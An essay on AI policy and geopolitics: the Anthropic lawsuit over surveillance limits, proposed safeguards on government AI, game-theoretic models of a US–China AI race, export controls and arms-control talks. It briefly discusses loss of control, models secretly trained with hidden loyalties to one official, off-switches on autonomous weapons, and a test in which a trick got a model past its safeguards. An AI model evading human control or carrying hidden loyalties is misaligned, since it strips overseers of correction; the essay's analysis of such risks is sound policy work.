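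The episode is mixed evidence of how well American checks on the government work. The president and his defence secretary tried to cripple a company that had refused to drop a limit on domestic surveillance. But the company criticised them publicly and sued, and a judge blocked most of the measures within a month. A Chinese company could hardly have challenged its government in this way. However, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court was reluctant to interfere during "an active military conflict". Courts often defer to the government in wartime, which may also be when a leader most wants to remove this check.

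### Elected officials or a supplier

The government's best argument is that Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how to defend the country, and Amodei was not elected. This argument does not depend on whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. If every supplier could add its own moral rules, a general might have to check a dozen contracts before using a dozen systems. Another company's rules might also be worse than Anthropic's. For example, a firm could refuse to help defend an ally because it wanted to sell to the attacker. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier "that reserves control over lawful military uses".

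Anthropic had much less control than this suggests. Its limits were only written terms, and it could not see whether officials followed them. The department could also have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. That is closer to declining business than to holding a veto. A supplier that offered help with most operations but required officials to call before the rest would be a more serious problem, and Michael says Anthropic offered him this arrangement.

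The government's argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful". In secret programmes, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and a court may not review their reasoning for years. The law on bought data was written before AI could make much use of it. Voters have never clearly chosen to let the government analyse everyone's movements, and Congress has not voted to authorise it in those terms.

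The government is right that a supplier should not make the final decision. Even a well-meaning supplier offers poor protection, because a competitor can accept the terms it refuses. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is a reason for Congress to write the limits into law, not for the executive to punish a company that refuses to sell without them. An executive that can punish such refusals will find it easier to get the single, obedient set of AI systems that Davidson and colleagues fear.

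### The safeguards proposed in June 2026

Amodei proposes four limits on a government's domestic use of AI. None appears to have become federal law by early December 2026, though a few existing rules partly overlap with them.

| Proposal | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons must answer to courts, legislation and senior human officers | A Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but the department can change it |
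| No fully autonomous weapons inside the country | The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of soldiers as police, and some states restrict armed drones |
| No bulk purchases of Americans' data for surveillance | The House passed a bill in 2024 that the Senate never voted on, and Montana passed its own law in 2025 |
| People facing government action can use AI as capable as the government's | Defendants in criminal cases have a right to a lawyer, but not to an AI model |

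The limit on bought data is the most practical. It would require agencies to get a warrant before buying information that they already need a warrant to demand from a phone company, so judges and police know how it would work. Investigators would lose some leads, and foreign spies could still buy what the FBI could not, though Congress could reduce those foreign purchases by restricting what brokers may sell to anyone. The limit would also need to cover data that agencies already hold, or ICE could go on using health records to find addresses.

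A ban on using autonomous weapons at home would give up little, because few people think American police need them. The ban would be easy to state, and violations would be fairly easy to spot. Its weakness is that the government could keep the same weapons for use abroad. A president planning a coup would already be breaking more serious laws, so the ban would work mainly by giving officers and engineers a clear reason to refuse to take part early on.

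Designing the weapons to obey only lawful authority would address that problem more directly. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or that developers could train the systems to recognise legitimate oversight. Both are difficult. An enemy who gained control of the switch could disarm the country. In a disputed election, when the safeguard would matter most, two people might each claim to be the lawful commander, and a drone would have to obey one of them or do nothing. Doing nothing seems the best default for drones used at home, but it might be disastrous for drones defending against an invasion.

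The right to equal AI is the most original and the vaguest of the four. It would help an immigrant in a deportation case, who has no right to a lawyer at public expense and may face an agency with much better software. But some of the government's models are secret, and it isn't clear who would pay to give millions of people equally good ones. A cheaper version would require the agency to disclose its AI's conclusions and let the person check them with their own model.

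Amodei also says that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to either governments or companies, and he wants stronger checks on companies such as his own. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Such a trust may restrain an executive who cares about the rules, but it would be less useful against one who had secretly trained the company's models to obey him. None of the four proposals requires an outside audit of models for hidden loyalties or prevents a few officials from keeping the strongest model to themselves. Those two gaps matter more than the details of the weapons rule, because a small group with sole control of the best AI could try to get around all the other limits.

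## What racing a rival does to the other risks

Auditing a model for hidden loyalties and testing whether it obeys anyone at all take time, and a government that thinks it is in a race will be tempted to skip both. So even people who are sure which country should lead in AI need to consider how trying to win would affect the other risks. The main ones are war, repression at home and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can't stop or correct them.

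### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. The classic account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). No world authority can enforce promises between states, so each has to protect itself, and many of the ways to do that make others less safe. Before the First World War, the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German colonies and trade. The British often overlooked this, but they saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them.

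Leaders make this worse when they don't notice that their own arms frighten others, and so conclude that only an aggressor could object to those arms. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty with a Bible verse about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is still unclear whether AI favours attackers, but its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair its owner's systems or to break into someone else's, and the data centre running it looks the same in both cases.

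Vulnerability also matters, because a state can wait to see what its rival does only if it could survive being cheated. The belief that AI could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage is therefore dangerous even if it is false, since a government that fears being disarmed has a reason to act before it has proof.

American officials worry about hacking and military defeat. China's leaders also fear for Party rule, so an American model that helps people organise or read banned news threatens them even if nobody in Washington plans an attack, and a weapons treaty would not remove that fear.

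The theory works best when both states would accept the status quo. Jervis also warned of the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their attempts to conciliate him helped bring on a war that devastated Europe. China wants to change the status quo over Taiwan, so reassurance alone is unlikely to settle that dispute.

### Three models of a race

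*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − enmity if another team wins safely, so when enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

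Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The second team could overtake the leader by being less safe than the leader, by slightly more than the size of the lead. That would be worth about (leader's safety − lead) to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth leader's safety × (1 − enmity). The leader can afford to be careful up to the point where these are equal, which is

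leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. Doubling the lead instead has the same effect. But the model assigns the lead by chance. A real country has to act to gain a lead, and if its actions make the rivalry more bitter, it may gain little or no safety.

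In the model, more information can also make disaster more likely. When two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities. With five fully informed teams, it is 67%. Teams that know a rival is close reduce safety to beat it. This is an argument against publicising how close a race is, but not against inspections to check that a rival is keeping a promise, because the model contains no promises.

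RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models only two countries and assumes that one of them will certainly build AGI. Each country chooses a careful route or a fast one. The first to finish gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either chooses the fast route, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as new weapons, war between great powers and loss of control. If both choose the same route, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one chooses the fast route, the careful country's chance falls to x.

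The table shows one country's expected payoffs when A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2. These numbers are invented.

| What happens | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 7 | 7 |
| This country hurries, its rival is careful | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Both hurry | 6 | 4 |
| This country is careful, its rival hurries | 4.2 | 2.2 |

When c is 1, hurrying pays better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore hurry and get 6, although both could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country does best by copying its rival. Both being careful is then a stable outcome, but so is both hurrying, and the difficulty is trust. The game changes from the first kind to the second when c rises above

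(0.5 − x) × (A − B),

which is 1.8 here. Racing is therefore the better choice for a country that expects a large prize for coming first, a much better chance of winning it by hurrying, and little shared danger.

In both columns, a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too. This depends on the questionable assumption that once one country hurries, both suffer the full harm, even if the careful country finishes first, and a second country hurrying adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If the second country's hurrying lowered each country's payoff by another 2, the payoff in the last column when both hurry would be only 2, and staying careful would be better even against a rival in a hurry.

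In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn smaller rewards from ordinary AI until it does. If c is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is stable as long as it earns at least 0.09 more per round than hurrying alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 0.8 more. The paper keeps this chance fixed, but the comparison suggests that restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. That is a good reason to negotiate early.

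The newest of the three models is the most favourable to restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence. Pausing slows a country down but makes its AI completely safe, while racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that country wins. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser then gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from losing control, on the same scale. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than a rival's victory.

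In their main example, a country whose rival is pausing should pause too if

C ≥ 5.2 × W × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

If the two countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, C has to be at least 1.6. If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8, so making defeat less terrible helps almost as much as making people more afraid of catastrophe. A country should pause while its rival races only if C is at least 8.9.

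Roussel and colleagues' formulas also show that a large lead can make the leader more careful and the laggard less so. Suppose one country has a 95% chance of winning if both pause. It should pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race unless C is at least 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to about 19%.

The 15% is the authors' estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. No real pause would be completely safe. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The authors' evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control consists mainly of open letters, American opinion polls, and summits and official actions from 2023 and 2024. President Trump has since revoked one of those actions, Biden's executive order on AI. None of the evidence shows how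 China's leaders rate the danger.

All three models give each team or state a single payoff, so none includes a separate payoff for the people a government represses. A ruler might see permanent control over those people as part of the prize, so racing could be a reasonable gamble for him even if it is a terrible one for them.

### Whether a long lead buys safety

Anthropic argues that the 12-to-24-month lead it wants democracies to have by 2028 would make AI development safer. When two countries are almost level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments are reluctant to pass rules that might slow their own side. A long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, and is also meant to give Washington leverage over Beijing.

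Anthropic's other reason is that Chinese developers seem less careful. It cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test measures how easily people can misuse a model, and is weak evidence about whether the model might escape control.

The formula in Armstrong and colleagues' paper supports part of the argument, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer. But this happens only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. A country 18 months ahead that used ten of those months for safety would be eight months ahead, roughly where the United States is now. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so it seems that little of it has been used this way.

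An American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory. A two-year lead over China would not reduce that competition unless the US government slowed them all together.

The main objection to seeking a long lead is that it could provoke the race that the lead is supposed to make safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if it believes that America is. They respond to an earlier version of the argument for a lead by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who hoped that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety. For his plan to work, they say, China would have to refrain from a preventive attack and then accept American terms, or else the United States would have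 to disarm it at a tolerable cost. Washington would also have to care about safety once it was ahead.

Some evidence supports the objection. Transformer reports that China's latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and that the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one national project. When the White House published an action plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that it made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is only one person's complaint, but it describes the effect we would expect in a security dilemma.

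However, China's goal of leading the world in AI dates from 2017, five years before the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. Roussel and colleagues also mention that Alibaba's head has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. China would compete whatever Washington did, but American policy could still affect whether Beijing keeps spreading AI through factories and offices or starts a secret crash programme. The objection is therefore much stronger against a declared American project to win superintelligence than against American companies simply staying ahead.

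Another problem with Anthropic's hope of leverage is that Beijing has a reason to make concessions only if it gets something in return. It most wants chips, and selling them would shorten the lead. If China expects the export controls to stay whatever it does, they will keep it weaker but give it little reason to negotiate.

### How much risk a race is worth

A small calculation shows how much extra danger a race could justify. In the starting case used earlier, a Chinese lead would make lasting repression on a world scale more likely by 0.08. Suppose racing raises America's chance of leading from 0.6 to 0.8:

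gain from racing = 0.08 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.016.

Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 1.6 percentage points to the risk of equally bad outcomes, such as nuclear war or loss of control. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Most risk that racing could add and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.6 points |
| A lead is ten times less likely to become dominance | 0.16 points |
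| The other disaster is twice as bad as lasting repression | 0.8 points |
| Racing raises the chance that a dominant America turns repressive from 20% to 25% | 0.8 points |
| Without racing, America's chance of leading would be only 0.2 | 4.8 points |

These allowances are small next to the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume for a race. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because if China would race anyway, much of the danger would remain even if the United States held back. The relevant figure is how much risk one country's decision to hurry adds, and nobody has measured that.

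Racing could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it helps the more careful country. If loss of control were five percentage points more likely under a Chinese lead than an American one, raising America's chance of leading by 20 percentage points would remove one point of risk. Racing could then add as much as 2.6 points of other risk and still be worthwhile.

The risk of war is as hard to estimate. Rendall and colleagues think a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each expect to win the same war. A government that feared its rival was about to pull far ahead might also attack first. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But Taiwan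 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise tension in a place where war is already possible.

Other specialists disagree about how much AI would change. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, partly because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still start a war.

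Sarah Kreps makes the best case for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but countries that think the winner takes everything have good reasons to keep secrets. A real race would therefore probably be faster without making it any easier for states to judge one another.

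An extra 1.6 points of risk is small, and a race to superintelligence between two nuclear powers could plausibly add more than that. Racing looks justified mainly to someone who thinks that a lead very often becomes dominance, that China would probably win if America held back, and that hurrying adds little danger of its own. Few people who fear superintelligence enough to think a lead very often becomes dominance will easily believe that hurrying adds little danger.

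### Export controls

A state can slow its rival instead of speeding up. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic thinks these controls are the main reason that China's laboratories are behind. It reports that executives at those laboratories name a shortage of computing power as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. One said that access to the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives want to buy the chips, so they have a reason to stress their need, but it would be odd for them to invent a weakness.

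Some chips also get past the export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The US government has also loosened the controls by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Nvidia calls the controls misguided, and the former White House adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. The effect of the controls on the American lead is uncertain because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built without them.

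Export controls probably have very little effect on today's repression. Suppose a billion people each send and receive a total of 2,000 words a day, and one chip running a small model can process 5,000 words a second. About 4,600 chips could process everything, a tiny share of what Huawei makes in a year. No realistic export control would keep a government from getting that many chips.

A more targeted measure has also had limited success. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on a trade blacklist for their part in repression in Xinjiang. One of them, iFlyTek, still went on to put its language model into dozens of courts and prosecutors' offices.

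Chip controls would matter more for forms of repression that don't exist yet. Running millions of AI agents, each following one person all day or doing an official's job, would take far more computing power than reading messages. The controls could delay that, which might give more time to the people who would suffer most. They might also limit Chinese sales abroad, though the buyers have other suppliers. Anthropic thinks China can spare older chips for foreign data centres only because it gets American ones to use at home.

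### A coalition of democracies

Amodei would build export controls into a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would agree on compatible safety rules and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the four he proposes for the United States. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards, and ideally every country would.

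This is the only policy here that would reward a government for limiting what it does to its own people. It would have the most influence over countries that want American chips and have no good substitute, such as the Gulf states that host data centres, and little over China, which would be outside it.

The rule would be hardest to enforce against a useful member. NATO's founding treaty referred to democracy and individual liberty, but Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed in 1949, and the alliance wanted its bases in the Azores. A Gulf monarchy with cheap energy and enormous data centres might get a similar exception. The United States does not yet meet the standard either, since Congress has not passed the safeguards. If the coalition let its strongest member ignore the rule, it would struggle to enforce it against the others.

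The coalition could also deepen the security dilemma. Its supporters would say that only repressive governments have anything to fear from it, much as Acheson did about NATO. Beijing would see a military alliance that was cutting off its chip supply and aimed to "contain and outcompete" governments like its own. A sincere offer of membership would help a little, but the Party could accept it only by giving up methods it thinks keep it in power.

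### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to talk about AI more seriously in autumn 2026. Axios reported in September that, after a summit, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), after the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

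Even modest talks could make a race less dangerous. Jervis thought states could build trust through a series of small exchanges, because each side would lose little if the other cheated on any one of them. Warning each other about an AI system that has escaped human control would be a good first exchange, since neither government wants the other to lose control.

The talks have done nothing about repression, as far as the public accounts show. "Human control" doesn't specify which humans, so a police state whose officers supervise every AI system would fully satisfy it. Bessent's version might help indirectly if it ever applied at home as well as in war, because it would keep in place people who could refuse an order.

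Cooperating with a rival on AI safety could also help it repress its people. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods for making AI do what people want, and recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for controlling AI would make a catastrophe less likely, but an AI that reliably obeys its owner is also more useful to a secret police force. The same research could protect humanity from a rogue Chinese model and stop a model from disobeying the Party. The exchange still seems worth making, because losing control of AI could harm everyone, including the people the Party represses. Methods for testing models and detecting dangerous behaviour would probably be the safest to share first.

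### A shared ban on the worst uses

Governments could also agree to ban particular uses of AI, whoever is ahead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits some kinds of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, but it exempts systems used only for national security. China and the United States have no comparable agreement.

The largest problem with an agreement between rivals is checking that each side complies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe AI as a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so often identical. To distinguish them, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisably different, for example with special hardware or watermarks.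 Tools of repression would be harder to separate from civilian ones, since the same camera network finds stolen cars and protesters. A promise without inspections may be worth little. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

A ban on mass surveillance would be almost impossible to verify in China, and Beijing would reject inspections of its police. A ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own people looks more practical. If armed drones attacked a crowd, thousands of people would see it, and many could film it on their phones. A government could still break the ban, but not easily in secret.

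Such a ban would not stop most of today's repression, but rulers would still need soldiers willing to fire. Either country could sign it without giving up any lead, and unlike chip controls, it would apply to whichever country won the race.
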